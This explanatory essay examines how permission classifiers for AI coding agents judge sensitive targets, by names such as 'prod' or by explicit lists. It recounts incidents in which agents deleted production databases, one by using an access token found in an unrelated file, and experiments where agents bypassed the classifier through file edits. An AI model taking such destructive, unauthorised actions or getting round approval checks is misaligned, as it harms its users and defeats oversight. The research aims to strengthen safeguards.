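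Katz and colleagues also traced paths from variables flagged as sensitive to places where data can leak, such as logs and error messages. Only 22.6% of those paths exposed anything. A second model, which examined the code along each path, raised this share to 87.2% while keeping 93.8% of the real exposures. A sensitive variable does not always lead to a leak, just as a sensitive target does not always make an action harmful, and judging either case takes information beyond the name.

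Scanners that look for secrets have an advantage over rules about host names because many passwords and access keys have a recognisable format. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) describes a search for sensitive information in the source files of scientific preprints. The researchers used the TruffleHog scanner along with 1,750 patterns for detecting secrets, and a laptop ran more than 150 million pattern searches in about 66 minutes. People and language models then filtered the findings.

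The researchers also excluded obvious placeholders, such as addresses at `example.com`. This is unusually safe, because internet standards reserve the domain for examples and no real company can use it. But no standard stops live servers from having "test" or "staging" in their host names.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

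The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions, and a single request removed the volume, which held the production database.

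Railway's backups of the volume disappeared too, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by April 27.

Crane and Railway's Abdelwahab (in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) published the same command. It sends a `volumeDelete` instruction to Railway's API and identifies the volume only as `3d2c42fb-...`, with the rest omitted. Identifiers in this format contain only digits, hyphens and the letters a to f, so they can't include "prod". The word doesn't appear elsewhere in the published command, so a name rule that checked only the command would not have fired.

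It is less clear whether the agent had seen a more informative name earlier, because neither account includes a log of the session. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes requests that list a project's volumes and give details of a volume in a particular environment. The agent may have got the identifier from such a request or from a file.

Even the volume's name might not have helped. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, another Railway customer, alfer-svg, describes a volume named `postgres-volume-R-MM` in an environment named `production`. If PocketOS used similar names, a rule would have found "production" only by looking up the environment. Railway's command-line program accepts a volume's name when deleting it, so whether a rule has a readable name to check or only an identifier can depend on the tool used.

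In the explanation Crane reproduces, the agent said it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the identifier was shared between environments. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation, and a model's explanation of its own mistake isn't a record of what happened.

The agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, or the volume may have existed in both environments. The public record doesn't settle what happened. The second explanation is possible because Railway distinguishes between a volume and its "instances" in particular environments. In a help thread, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a user recalls that creating a volume without specifying an environment used to create an instance in every one. If PocketOS had a volume like that, the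 agent could have read the name "staging" correctly and still deleted production data. A rule would then have needed to check every environment attached to the volume.

Other safeguards wouldn't have depended on the name. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion if the volume belonged only to production. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted this way. Abdelwahab says that a suitable type existed but that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway has since made all deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, whatever the volume's name. Auto mode's rule against deleting data-holding resources the agent didn't create could also apply to a resource with an opaque identifier, although PocketOS was using a different product.

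*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 92 public reports of agent failures without an attacker, 87 of them involving real harm. The registry includes only disclosed cases, so it can't be used to estimate failure rates or how often an uninformative name contributes to a failure.

In another case, from July 2026, the command contained the misleading word "shadow". Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's account of how Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal web project. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. One Prisma command takes the address of a "shadow" database, a temporary one that Prisma empties before rebuilding the structure. The agent instead gave the live database's address in the option `--shadow-database-url`,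 and Prisma reset all 22 tables.

A model that judged the target by the words around it would have found "shadow", which suggests something disposable. The word described the role the agent gave the database in that command, but the database still held the site's users and reviews. To catch the mistake, a permission system would have had to compare the target's address with that of the live database. Antipov reports that the developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources, but the site still needed rebuilding.

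## What permission classifiers do with names and written boundaries

A permission classifier can consider a name along with the rest of a command and the user's request, so it could in principle do better than text matching. Three experiments from 2026 give some idea of how well current models do this. They cover development and production targets, short and detailed rules, and pairs of commands with identical text but different effects.

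### Development and production targets in auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests for routine operations work. The agent had to delete stale code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart unhealthy services or delete stored files. Each task came in 32 versions, which differed in how explicit the instruction was, how many targets it covered and how risky the setting was. Low-risk targets typically had names like `job-dev-4812-a`, and their high-risk counterparts had names like `job-prod-4812-a`.

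An answer key listed the targets the user had authorised the agent to change, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Ji and colleagues added similar targets that the agent was supposed to leave alone. For example, `job-prod-4812-s` had the same ticket number as an authorised target but belonged to one of the user's colleagues. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus compared each action with the answer key, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

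In the table, a hit is an unauthorised action that auto mode blocked, and a false alarm is an authorised action that it blocked. The last two rows give d′ and c, calculated from these counts.

| | Low-risk ("dev") tasks | High-risk ("prod") tasks |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Unauthorised actions | 67 | 75 |
| Of these, blocked | 8 | 19 |
| Authorised actions | 65 | 46 |
| Of these, blocked | 6 | 16 |
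| Miss rate | 88.1% | 74.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.2% | 34.8% |
| d′ | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| c | 1.25 | 0.53 |

Auto mode blocked 11% of all actions in the low-risk tasks and 29% in the high-risk ones. c is lower for the high-risk tasks because auto mode blocked more readily there. But d′ is close to zero in both columns, so auto mode hardly separated unauthorised actions from authorised ones in either setting. The negative value for the high-risk tasks means it blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the unauthorised ones. It blocked 35 actions in the high-risk tasks, of which 19 were unauthorised, whereas blocking 35 at random would have stopped about 22 unauthorised actions on average.

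Blocking more readily in production can be reasonable, since a wrong action there does more harm. But a lower threshold for blocking is only useful if the classifier can distinguish wrong actions from acceptable ones to some degree. If d′ is zero, it can't, and the best policy is to block everything or nothing, depending on how much harm wrong actions and false alarms do. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of refusing them, which would at least make false alarms less disruptive.

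The figures are too uncertain to show that the separation got worse in the high-risk tasks. Even if all the actions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for d′ would be about −0.4 to 0.7 in the low-risk tasks and about −0.8 to 0.2 in the high-risk ones. The intervals for the miss rates also overlap, but those for the false-alarm rates (3% to 17% and 21% to 49%) don't, so the rise in false alarms is better established.

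Both d′ values are far below the 3.6 calculated from Anthropic's own error rates. Ji and colleagues chose hard cases, and they warn against treating their figures as error rates for ordinary work. They tested the April 2026 version of auto mode, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

### Problems with the dev and prod comparison

The classifier did not evaluate 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits to files in the working directory, which auto mode allows without a check. The agent often couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, so it edited the file that listed the jobs or stored files instead. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unauthorised, and all 51 count as misses.

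Leaving out the edits doesn't improve the separation between unauthorised and authorised actions. On the other 160 actions, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, a d′ of about −0.06. But the edits could explain part of the rise in false alarms. In three of the job-cancelling pairs, the agent made four or five file edits in the dev version and none in the prod version. Auto mode couldn't have blocked those edits, so they lower the dev false-alarm rate. At the extreme, if all 42 authorised edits belonged to low-risk tasks, the classifier's own false-alarm rate on those tasks would be 26%, much closer to the 35% on high-risk tasks.

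The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the names. Requests about dev jobs mentioned "the workbench lane", and requests about prod jobs mentioned "the shared-use lane". Requests about services used "lower-risk lane" and "shared-impact lane". The classifier receives the user's messages, so it may have reacted to these phrases rather than to "prod". The agent sometimes took "shared-use" to mean dev and cancelled dev jobs, and those actions still count as high-risk. The branch tasks had no dev or prod names, and low risk meant a branch on the user's own machine while high risk meant one on the shared server.

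Another problem is that a sensitive action can still be authorised. The user may have asked for a production service to be restarted, but 13 of the 22 false alarms were blocked restarts, mostly of production services. Some of these were retries, which count as separate actions.

The labels also look inconsistent. In the storage tasks, an agent that deleted exactly the right file by editing the list counted as unauthorised because it had bypassed the proper tool, but the same shortcut counted as authorised in the job tasks. The inconsistency matters because the storage tasks account for 78 of the 115 misses. The published log also counts an edit to a colleague's job as authorised, although the answer key lists that job as one to preserve. Random labelling errors pull d′ towards zero, so the classifier may have done somewhat better than the table shows.

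The branch tasks avoid the problem with file edits, because the agent used ordinary Git commands throughout. The user was Alex, and one of the tempting wrong targets was `alice/cleanup-auth-4812-old`, a branch with another person's name in it. The log contains 21 deletions that included Alice's branch:

- On the user's own machine, auto mode allowed all ten.
- On the shared server, it blocked five of eleven. It also blocked two of the six deletions there that covered only the branches Alex had asked the agent to delete.

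The classifier made little use here of a name that could have helped it. Many of the requests were for "my" stale branches, which can't describe a command that deletes both Alex's and Alice's branches. In eight of the 21 cases, however, the request was for "the" stale branches in a range of tickets, so it was defensible to include Alice's.

The classifier may have lacked the facts it needed to judge the jobs and services. Only the project's own files, which aren't part of the classifier's input, connected "the shared-use lane" with the prod jobs. A sentence about the lanes in the standing description of the infrastructure might have helped, but Ji and colleagues didn't test one.

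The classifier reacted to risk, whereas risk barely influenced the agents that Ji and colleagues tested with vague instructions. But its added caution had little effect on the results. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without any permission checks and 42 with auto mode. It safely completed five more service-restart tasks with auto mode, but auto mode correctly blocked only one action in that group, so chance may explain much of the gain.

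### Short rules and detailed rules

Better instructions can make a classifier better at distinguishing actions it should block from those it should allow, as well as more cautious. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared one-sentence rules with longer versions that spell out what each rule covers and what it doesn't. Beno works for Agent Approve, which builds a permission product based on such rules and has adopted the longer versions.

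The test used 2,643 synthetic tool calls from 106 scenarios. GPT-6 wrote and labelled them, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing GPT-6's labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of the labels. Some of the harmless calls resembled dangerous ones, such as a dry run that only lists the files a command would delete. The main results come from 44 scenarios that Beno set aside until the tests.

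Most of the classifiers were decision models, which return a probability for each question and don't write text. They are fast enough to check every action. TypeSafe's Jev 1.14 typically answered in 0.12 seconds. Each model judged every call against 27 rules at once, and the main results cover the 23 rules for blocking an action or asking the user about it.

One of these rules covers permanent deletion. Its short version, a single sentence, describes this as deleting files, database records or stored objects without moving them to a recoverable trash. The long version adds that deleting a disposable build folder still counts. A dry run doesn't count, and neither does writing a note that contains a delete command.

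The table compares Jev with Clef Flash, a weaker model from Cloudflare. Recall is measured on rule violations, and an interruption is a harmless action that triggered at least one of the 23 rules.

| Rule text | Jev: recall | Jev: harmless actions interrupted | Clef Flash: recall | Clef Flash: harmless actions interrupted |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| One-sentence definition | 89.3% | 30.6% | 54.0% | 12.3% |
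| Definition with examples and counterexamples | 98.2% | 4.8% | 80.1% | 11.1% |
| The same, with concrete names removed from the examples | 98.4% | 5.2% | 70.1% | 9.1% |

Jev's misses and false alarms both fell, which changing the threshold alone cannot achieve. Its false-alarm rate for individual rules fell from 2.5% to 0.8%, so d′ rose from about 3.2 to 4.5. Recall rose for all 23 models compared, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them also had fewer false alarms.

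False alarms also add up when many rules apply to each action. With the short rules, Jev had a false-alarm rate of 2.5% on each of 23 rules and interrupted 31% of harmless actions. It would have interrupted 44% if the errors had been independent, but the figure was lower partly because several rules can fire wrongly on the same action. Adding more name rules to a permission system will probably increase interruptions in a similar way.

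Part of the improvement comes from how Beno defined a correct answer. The labels follow the detailed boundaries, so a model given only the short rule could be marked wrong for a reasonable interpretation. Someone might sensibly think a rule about permanent deletion doesn't cover a build folder that the next build will recreate. The longer text specified which interpretation Beno wanted. That helps an organisation with its own policy, but it isn't the same as getting better at recognising harm.

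The results held up reasonably well on 16 scenarios that Beno added later, where Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6% and it interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15. All the cases were synthetic, and people checked only some of the labels.

### Public names and private names

Beno replaced the names of commands, tools and services in the examples with general descriptions to test his expectation that the examples helped mainly by giving the models words to match. Recall stayed within half a point for the ten strongest models but fell by 2 to 10 points for six weaker ones. Strong models apparently don't need a rule to list every dangerous command, because they already know what common commands do.

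Names may still matter, since Beno removed them only from the rules and left the real command names in the actions that the models judged. Those names are also public, so a model can learn in training that `kubectl delete` removes something from a cluster. It can't know that `heron` is one company's customer database unless someone writes that down.

Replacing "prod" in a rule about hosts with "servers that customers depend on" might therefore do little harm, because a strong model would probably still connect that description with payments-prod-2.

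Beno's study offers little evidence about targets like `heron`. Only three of the 23 rules concern production systems, and they account for 91 of the 1,610 rule violations in the main test. The scores also exclude labels that nobody could settle from the action alone. The label for a command on a database with an uninformative name might well be one of these. Beno also made a version of the test that includes trusted facts about the project, but he leaves open how much such facts would help.

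The rules classify actions by kind, not by target. The rule on permanent deletion, for example, doesn't distinguish between dropping a scratch table and dropping a table of customer orders. One rule that permits pushes to a specific repository is closer to a list entry, but the main results exclude it.

In another comparison, Beno rewrote the examples and counterexamples as ordinary paragraphs. Recall stayed within half a point for three strong models, including Jev, but fell by 6.4 points for Clef Flash. This is encouraging for auto mode, whose environment entries are in prose. An organisation can probably write its entries in either format if the classifier is a strong model.

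More detailed rules can't make up for missing information about an action. When Beno cut very long actions short, recall on them fell from 100% to 65.2% for each of ten models. The test had only 20 such actions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the identical results suggest that the missed violations were in the parts he removed.

### Commands with identical text

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested what happens when the text contains no useful evidence. They created 102 pairs of tasks, each pair with one harmless and one dangerous version. Both versions had the same user request and the same agent command, word for word. The command did what the user wanted in both, but in the dangerous version it also damaged a file the user hadn't mentioned.

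Wu and colleagues compared several existing approvers with their own system, Caper. Caper runs each command in an isolated container and records its effects, such as which files it changes and which network connections it attempts. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

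| Approver | Evidence | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless twins blocked |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Auto mode | Text | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard, a model that scores tool calls | Text | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies written policies | Text | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Caper | Text and observed effects | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The text-only approvers have near-equal rates because of the design. An approver that reads only text can't favour one of two commands with the same text except by chance, so its d′ is zero however capable the model is. Caper's rates give a d′ of about 3.3.

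The model inside Caper blocked far more of the harmless twins when it had to work without the observed effects. With only the command, it blocked 52% of the twins, and 44% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the whole conversation, harm fell to 18%, but the model blocked 62% of the twins. The extra text seems to have made the model more cautious without helping it tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, much as auto mode blocked more in the high-risk tasks. Adding a prediction of the effects reduced harm to 4%, but the model still blocked 62% of the twins. With the observed effects, harm was 8% and the model blocked only 1% of the twins.

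These pairs are an extreme case, because text usually gives some sign of danger. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. These figures use Wu and colleagues' corrected scoring of the benchmark. Caper also did best under the original scoring, with harm in 9.0% of tasks, compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. The overall rates could well differ with Anthropic's own model, but it still couldn't distinguish between identical texts.

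Observed effects are a good substitute for names when the target is a local file, but they are much less useful when it is a remote server. Caper's container has no network access, because restoring a container can't undo a change to an outside system. If an agent ran `ssh payments-prod-2`, Caper could record the attempted connection and its destination, but not what the agent would have done after connecting. The approver would again have to judge the target by its name or address, or by what someone had written about it.

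Even with a complete record of the effects, an approver couldn't always tell whether they matter. Comparing the effects with the request catches damage the user didn't ask for. But if the user asks to delete a table without realising it is in use, the approver needs separate information about the table.

### Testing a name rule against a list

None of these experiments compares a name rule with a list of targets. Ji and colleagues gave auto mode no list of sensitive targets, Beno's detailed rules describe actions, and Wu and colleagues kept the text the same within each pair. Together, the experiments support a limited role for names, which can signal that an action deserves more caution but often can't establish whether the user authorised it or what it will do. It is still unclear how many more sensitive targets a classifier would protect with a list.

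A direct test would have to vary a target's name and role separately, using both live and disposable servers, with and without "prod" in their names. The test would run the same commands with the default name rule, with a list, and with both, while keeping the user's request the same. This would avoid the main weakness of the dev and prod comparison, where the wording of the request changed along with the target.

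Such a study would also need to be larger than the experiments with auto mode so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the invented inventory (70% against 60%), it would need about 350 sensitive targets for each method, or fewer if it tested both methods on the same targets. The list would have to come from people who work with the infrastructure, because a list copied from the answer key would automatically contain every sensitive target.

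## Flagging by list: who writes it and what it leaves out

An explicit list can include `heron`, the code-named customer database, but the list in the invented inventory left out 20 of the 50 sensitive targets. How much a real list leaves out depends largely on where its entries come from.

### Where the entries come from

The simplest way to write the list is from memory. People who run a payment system can usually name its servers without looking anything up, including the ones with odd names. They are more likely to forget a database that another team runs, or one that has worked without problems for years.

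An asset inventory, an organisation's register of its machines and software, includes systems that staff have forgotten. But it contains only what people registered, so it may omit a server that a team set up in a hurry. It may also be too coarse, listing a database server but not the one table on it that matters.

Cloud tags are labels, such as `environment: production`, that people or provisioning tools attach to resources. Software can collect every resource with a given tag in seconds and repeat the search every day. The resulting list leaves out untagged resources and anything running outside that cloud provider, and the tags can be wrong, just as names can.

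The last source is a scan of recent activity, which Claude Code's `/auto-mode-setup` command uses to draft environment entries. According to Anthropic, the command reads the project's instructions, configuration files and repository addresses, and the user's existing settings. It collects the hosts, storage buckets and command names from commands the agent ran in recent sessions on that project. With the user's permission, it also reads the first word of each command in the shell history and the names and addresses of other repositories on the machine.

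A scan like this can't find a production database that the agent has never touched and the project's files don't mention. The developer may have connected to heron by hand many times, but the first word of `ssh heron` is `ssh`. The user can review the draft before accepting it, though a wrong entry is easier to spot than a missing one.

Recent activity is more useful for identifying trusted places than sensitive ones. A repository that an agent pushes to every day probably belongs on the trust list. But an agent may have little reason to touch the company's most sensitive databases, so they are less likely to appear in its recent sessions.

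Combining two sources finds more targets than either does alone. If people compile the two lists separately, the overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many targets both lists miss. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one list has n₁ sensitive targets, the other has n₂, and m are on both, the estimated total is

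N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The second list contains a share m/n₁ of the targets on the first, and the formula assumes that it contains the same share of all sensitive targets. Suppose the company has 30 sensitive targets on a list written from memory and 30 on a list built from cloud tags, with 18 on both. The estimated total is 50. The two lists together contain 42 different targets, so about eight are missing from both.

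The formula underestimates the total if the same targets tend to end up on both lists. That is likely, because well-known systems are easy to remember and people usually tag them properly. With 25 targets on both lists, the estimate would be only 36. The company would already have listed 35 and might conclude it was nearly finished, when it had missed 15 of the 50.

### Missing entries and unrecognised entries

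A permission system can fail to flag a sensitive target because nobody listed it, in which case better matching doesn't help, or because the system doesn't recognise a listed target in a command, in which case adding entries doesn't help. If the list contains 60% of the sensitive targets and the system recognises 90% of those, it flags 54% of all sensitive targets.

A listed target goes unrecognized when a command refers to it in another way, for example if a script connects to heron at `10.0.4.17` or through an alias such as `customer-db`. Fixed text rules can miss even a slightly different command. Anthropic warns that a rule to ask the user before any `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another directory. The classifier would probably recognize the second command as a push, but not connect the address or alias to heron unless the list includes them.

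An entry can also be in a place that the permission system doesn't read. The classifier ignores auto mode entries in a project's own settings files, because a repository could otherwise bring its own permissive rules. A team's list of sensitive hosts has no effect there. The command `claude auto-mode config` prints the entries that the classifier uses, so this mistake is easy to find if someone checks. Another command has a model review a user's custom entries for problems such as ambiguity, but that doesn't help with a host that nobody listed.

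### Which way an omission fails

If the company's own package registry isn't on auto mode's trust list, the classifier may block a legitimate upload to it. This is a false alarm, and the developer finds out immediately. If a sensitive host is missing from the list of sensitive remote targets, and that list has replaced the default, the rule against remote shells doesn't apply to it. This is a miss, and nobody may find out until something goes wrong. (Other rules can still catch particular actions, such as deleting a database the agent didn't create.)

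Wrong entries have the opposite effects:

| Mistake | List of trusted places | List of sensitive targets |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| An entry is missing, or the system doesn't recognise it | Legitimate action blocked (false alarm) | Dangerous action allowed (miss) |
| An entry doesn't belong, or the system takes another target for it | Dangerous action allowed (miss) | Legitimate action blocked (false alarm) |

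Anthropic suggests that organisations start with the defaults, add their main repositories and services, then their domains and storage buckets, and fill in the rest as blocks occur. This works for a trust list because each important omission eventually causes a block. It can't complete a list of sensitive targets, because leaving a target off that list doesn't cause a block.

If a user has no environment entries, Claude Code offers to run the setup command after several blocks. Most users probably just want the blocks to stop at that point, so they may not think much about what else the agent should stay away from.

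Salesforce's *Safety Mode* describes a list whose owner can choose how to treat anything left off it. The feature is part of a command-line tool for Salesforce's online-shop platform and is partly meant to make the tool safer for AI agents. The owner can set a safety level for each instance, or separate installation. In one example, the development instance has no restrictions, the staging instance blocks deletions unless someone confirms them, and the production instance is read-only.

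An instance without a level has no restrictions, so if the owner forgets to set one for a production instance, an agent can delete things there. The owner can prevent this by setting a global level that bans deletions, which covers even instances that nobody listed. But the strictest level applies, so the ban also blocks deletions on the development instance, even if its own level is "none", until someone writes an explicit rule to allow them.

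### Fail-safe defaults and "enumerating badness"

Security engineers have long preferred to block whatever a list leaves out. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers, including fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. They argued that a faulty rule for granting access usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty rule for excluding people usually lets someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. They also expected that some objects in any large system would not get enough thought, so refusal was the safer default for those.

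Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter and people inside may use only in an emergency. But refusing isn't always safe, since a door that stayed locked during a fire would be deadly. Similarly, blocking an agent halfway through moving a database could do more harm than letting it finish.

Ranum (2005), who designed early firewalls, made a harsher version of the argument in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. The first idea on the list is "default permit", which means allowing everything except what someone has forbidden, as when network managers blocked a few risky services and let all other traffic through. The second is "enumerating badness", which means trying to list everything harmful, as antivirus programs do.

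Ranum argued against such lists partly because of the numbers involved. A typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, with hundreds of new threats appearing each month, whereas Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Listing those 30 and blocking everything else would be much easier. Ranum also answered the objection that a large company can't know all the software it depends on, saying that a chief technology officer ought to have at least a rough idea.

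Infrastructure, by contrast, usually has fewer sensitive targets than ordinary ones. The invented inventory has 50 sensitive targets and 950 ordinary ones, so listing the sensitive ones takes much less work. Unlike viruses, the targets also don't change to avoid detection. A company's own staff create its databases, and the company could in principle find them all. But Ranum also argued that under default permit "what you don't know can hurt you", and that applies to a forgotten database regardless of how many databases there are.

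In *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, Schneier defended blacklists for places where almost everyone is welcome. A casino lets in everybody except the few people in its black book, while an office door opens only for people with a key. Schneier thought it made no sense to restrict users to approved software on most computers, because they run such varied programs, except on something like a shared machine in a hotel lobby. Schneier also worried about who would control the approved list, citing Apple's control over iPhone apps. Miessler, a security writer, had major objections to Ranum's essay but still thought it was a great idea to allow only what is known to be good.

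Whether a list of permitted targets is practical depends on how many targets the agent needs. On a developer's machine, an agent may need hundreds of ordinary files and services in a day, so stopping it at each unfamiliar one would be impractical. An agent whose task is to restart one service needs very little, so a short list works. A company can also list ordinary targets in groups. If every machine in one cloud account is disposable, a single entry can cover hundreds of them, and everything outside the account stays flagged until someone clears it.

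Ranum's work suggests a way to find omissions. An early version of Ranum's program for analysing firewall logs looked for known signs of trouble. A later version discarded entries known to be uninteresting and showed the rest, which revealed problems Ranum would never have thought to look for. A company could similarly record every target its agents reach, remove the ones it knows are ordinary, and have someone review the rest. This would catch a forgotten database once an agent had connected to it, though possibly too late to prevent harm.

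### Power companies' lists of critical assets

The North American power grid is a large-scale example of organisations listing their own sensitive targets. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops the grid's reliability standards, required companies to identify their critical assets and the computer systems that could be used to manipulate them. An asset was critical if its loss or degradation would affect the reliability or operability of the grid. Each company used its own risk assessment to decide which assets met that definition.

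Assante (2009), then NERC's chief security officer, reported survey results for the second half of 2008 in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*. Only 31% of responding companies had listed at least one critical asset. The share was 29% among owners and operators of power plants and just under 63% among owners of transmission lines.

Assante expected low numbers from small companies, since most of them own nothing of the highest priority, but suspected that others had left out assets that qualified. One reason may have been that engineers design the grid to survive the loss of its most important single component, so few components look critical one at a time. But an attacker with network access could disable many at once or misuse equipment while it was still running.

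Lists of what agents should treat as sensitive can go wrong in the same way. If a company keeps three copies of a customer database, it can lose any one of them without much harm, so someone who considers each copy separately might leave all three off the list. An agent with credentials for all three could then delete every copy.

Assante thought that some companies had used an "add in" approach, starting from an empty list and adding assets that seemed critical. Assante recommended a "rule out" approach, in which every asset counts as critical until the company shows otherwise, so an asset that nobody considers stays on the list.

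The survey did not establish how many critical assets were missing. Wellinghoff (2009), who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, pointed out in *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter* that the survey counted small and large companies equally, so the 29% figure didn't measure how much of the country's generating capacity was on the lists. Wellinghoff still considered the results a serious concern.

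Wellinghoff also noted that the standards gave companies considerable discretion over which of their equipment counted as critical and so had to meet the security requirements. This gave them a reason to keep their lists short, although neither letter accuses any company of doing so deliberately. A developer who lists the hosts an agent may not enter freely has a similar conflict of interest, because each entry can mean more interruptions.

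The commission had told NERC to add outside review and approval of the lists. NERC's *Security Guideline for the Electricity Sector* (November 2009) gave non-binding advice on identifying critical assets. NERC later replaced the companies' own assessments with fixed criteria, such as the generating capacity of a power plant. A company could write similar criteria for agents, such as a rule that every database holding customer records must be listed. That would leave less to the list writer's judgement, but someone would still have to find those databases.

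An administrator can partly limit developers' discretion in auto mode. Anthropic lets developers add to the environment entries in an organisation's centrally managed settings, but not remove them. A developer can still write a personal allow rule that makes an exception to some of the organisation's blocking rules. Anthropic recommends fixed deny rules for actions that must never run.

### Missing and incorrect records on the terrorist watchlist

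Auditors have examined the US government's terrorist watchlist more thoroughly than the power companies' lists. Officials created the watchlist in 2004 by merging lists from several agencies, and border officers, visa officials and police check names against it. FBI policy required agents to nominate every subject of an international terrorism investigation and most subjects of domestic ones. Auditors could therefore compare the watchlist with the FBI's case files.

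*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examined 216 investigations at three field offices. In 32 of them (15%), the FBI had failed to nominate to the watchlist at least one person it should have. The report also found that 78% of the initial nominations reviewed had missed the FBI's deadlines. Several people whose names matched late or missing entries had tried to cross the border in the meantime.

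The sample covered only three offices, so 15% isn't a reliable national figure. But these people were under active investigation, and trained staff had a written duty to nominate them. A software team that lists its databases from memory, with no such duty and no one checking, could easily do worse.

The FBI improved. According to Courthouse News, a later audit found no cases where agents had failed to nominate the subject of an investigation. Agents still withheld some other names because the bureau's directions were inconsistent.

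Nominated names did not always reach the people doing the checks. A 2007 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found 20 records of known or suspected terrorists that were not available to all the screeners who should have had them. This was partly because the centre in charge of the watchlist kept two linked copies of the database, one that received new names and another that sent them to most of the screening systems.

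The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Data Accuracy and Timeliness* reports that auditors compared the two copies, which were supposed to be identical, and found that their totals differed by 18 records out of nearly 690,000. A closer check ten days later found five records missing from the outgoing copy and 33 that appeared only there. Comparing totals alone would have understated the problem, because missing and surplus records partly cancel out.

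One of the five missing records was never passed on from the first copy, and the person stayed off the screening systems for more than three months. Three were lost when an import stopped partway through. The last was removed by a delayed deletion, which the system carried out only after officials had put the person back on the list. The technical staff already knew that the totals sometimes differed but apparently hadn't looked into it. A company that copies its list of sensitive hosts to several permission systems could lose entries in the same ways, so it should compare the entries themselves.

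Many of the records that did reach screeners contained errors. The auditors checked 105 records that had been through routine quality control and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. They also found 6,262 records that seemed to duplicate others, and at least 20% of the duplicate sets contained discrepancies. One record described a person as "armed and dangerous with violent tendencies", but a second record for the same person left this out, so an officer who saw only the second would have had no warning.

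The watchlist also contained people who didn't belong there. A special review of the No Fly list, which bars people from boarding planes, concluded that it should shrink from 71,872 records to 34,230. The auditors tested 15 of the reviewed records and found virtually no errors, so careful checking worked, though it took about six months. The 2009 audit also criticised nominations that gave little or no reason for suspecting the person, some of which had no process for removal. Whoever inherits a list of hosts will have similar trouble deciding whether to keep an entry that gives only a name, particularly as the list ages.

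Complaints are a poor way to find missing entries. By February 2007, the watchlist centre had closed 388 complaints from people who believed the watchlist had caused them trouble, and it had changed or deleted 45% of the records involved. Travellers have good reason to report being wrongly stopped, but nobody would complain about being wrongly let through.

### Recognising a listed name

Screeners also had to decide whether the person in front of them was the person on the list. When a name appeared to match, they called a central office, which handled more than 99,000 of these calls between December 2003 and May 2007. The office concluded that it was the person on the list in 53.4% of the calls and someone else in 43.4%. It couldn't decide in the remaining 3.2%.

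The centre put the number of people screened at about 270 million a month. If that held for the whole period, about one screening in 260,000 led to a call about the wrong person, though officers may also have cleared some people without calling. Listed people were so rare that even this low rate produced nearly as many wrong calls as correct ones.

Aliases make recognition harder. The watchlist contained more than 1.1 million identities at the end of 2008, but only about 400,000 people, because one person can have several records. Each extra alias helps screeners recognise someone who uses it but can also match innocent people. A passport number or other specific identifier can reduce both missed matches and false ones. FBI policy required its agents to add any they discovered, but they didn't update the record in 67% of the cases where it needed an update.

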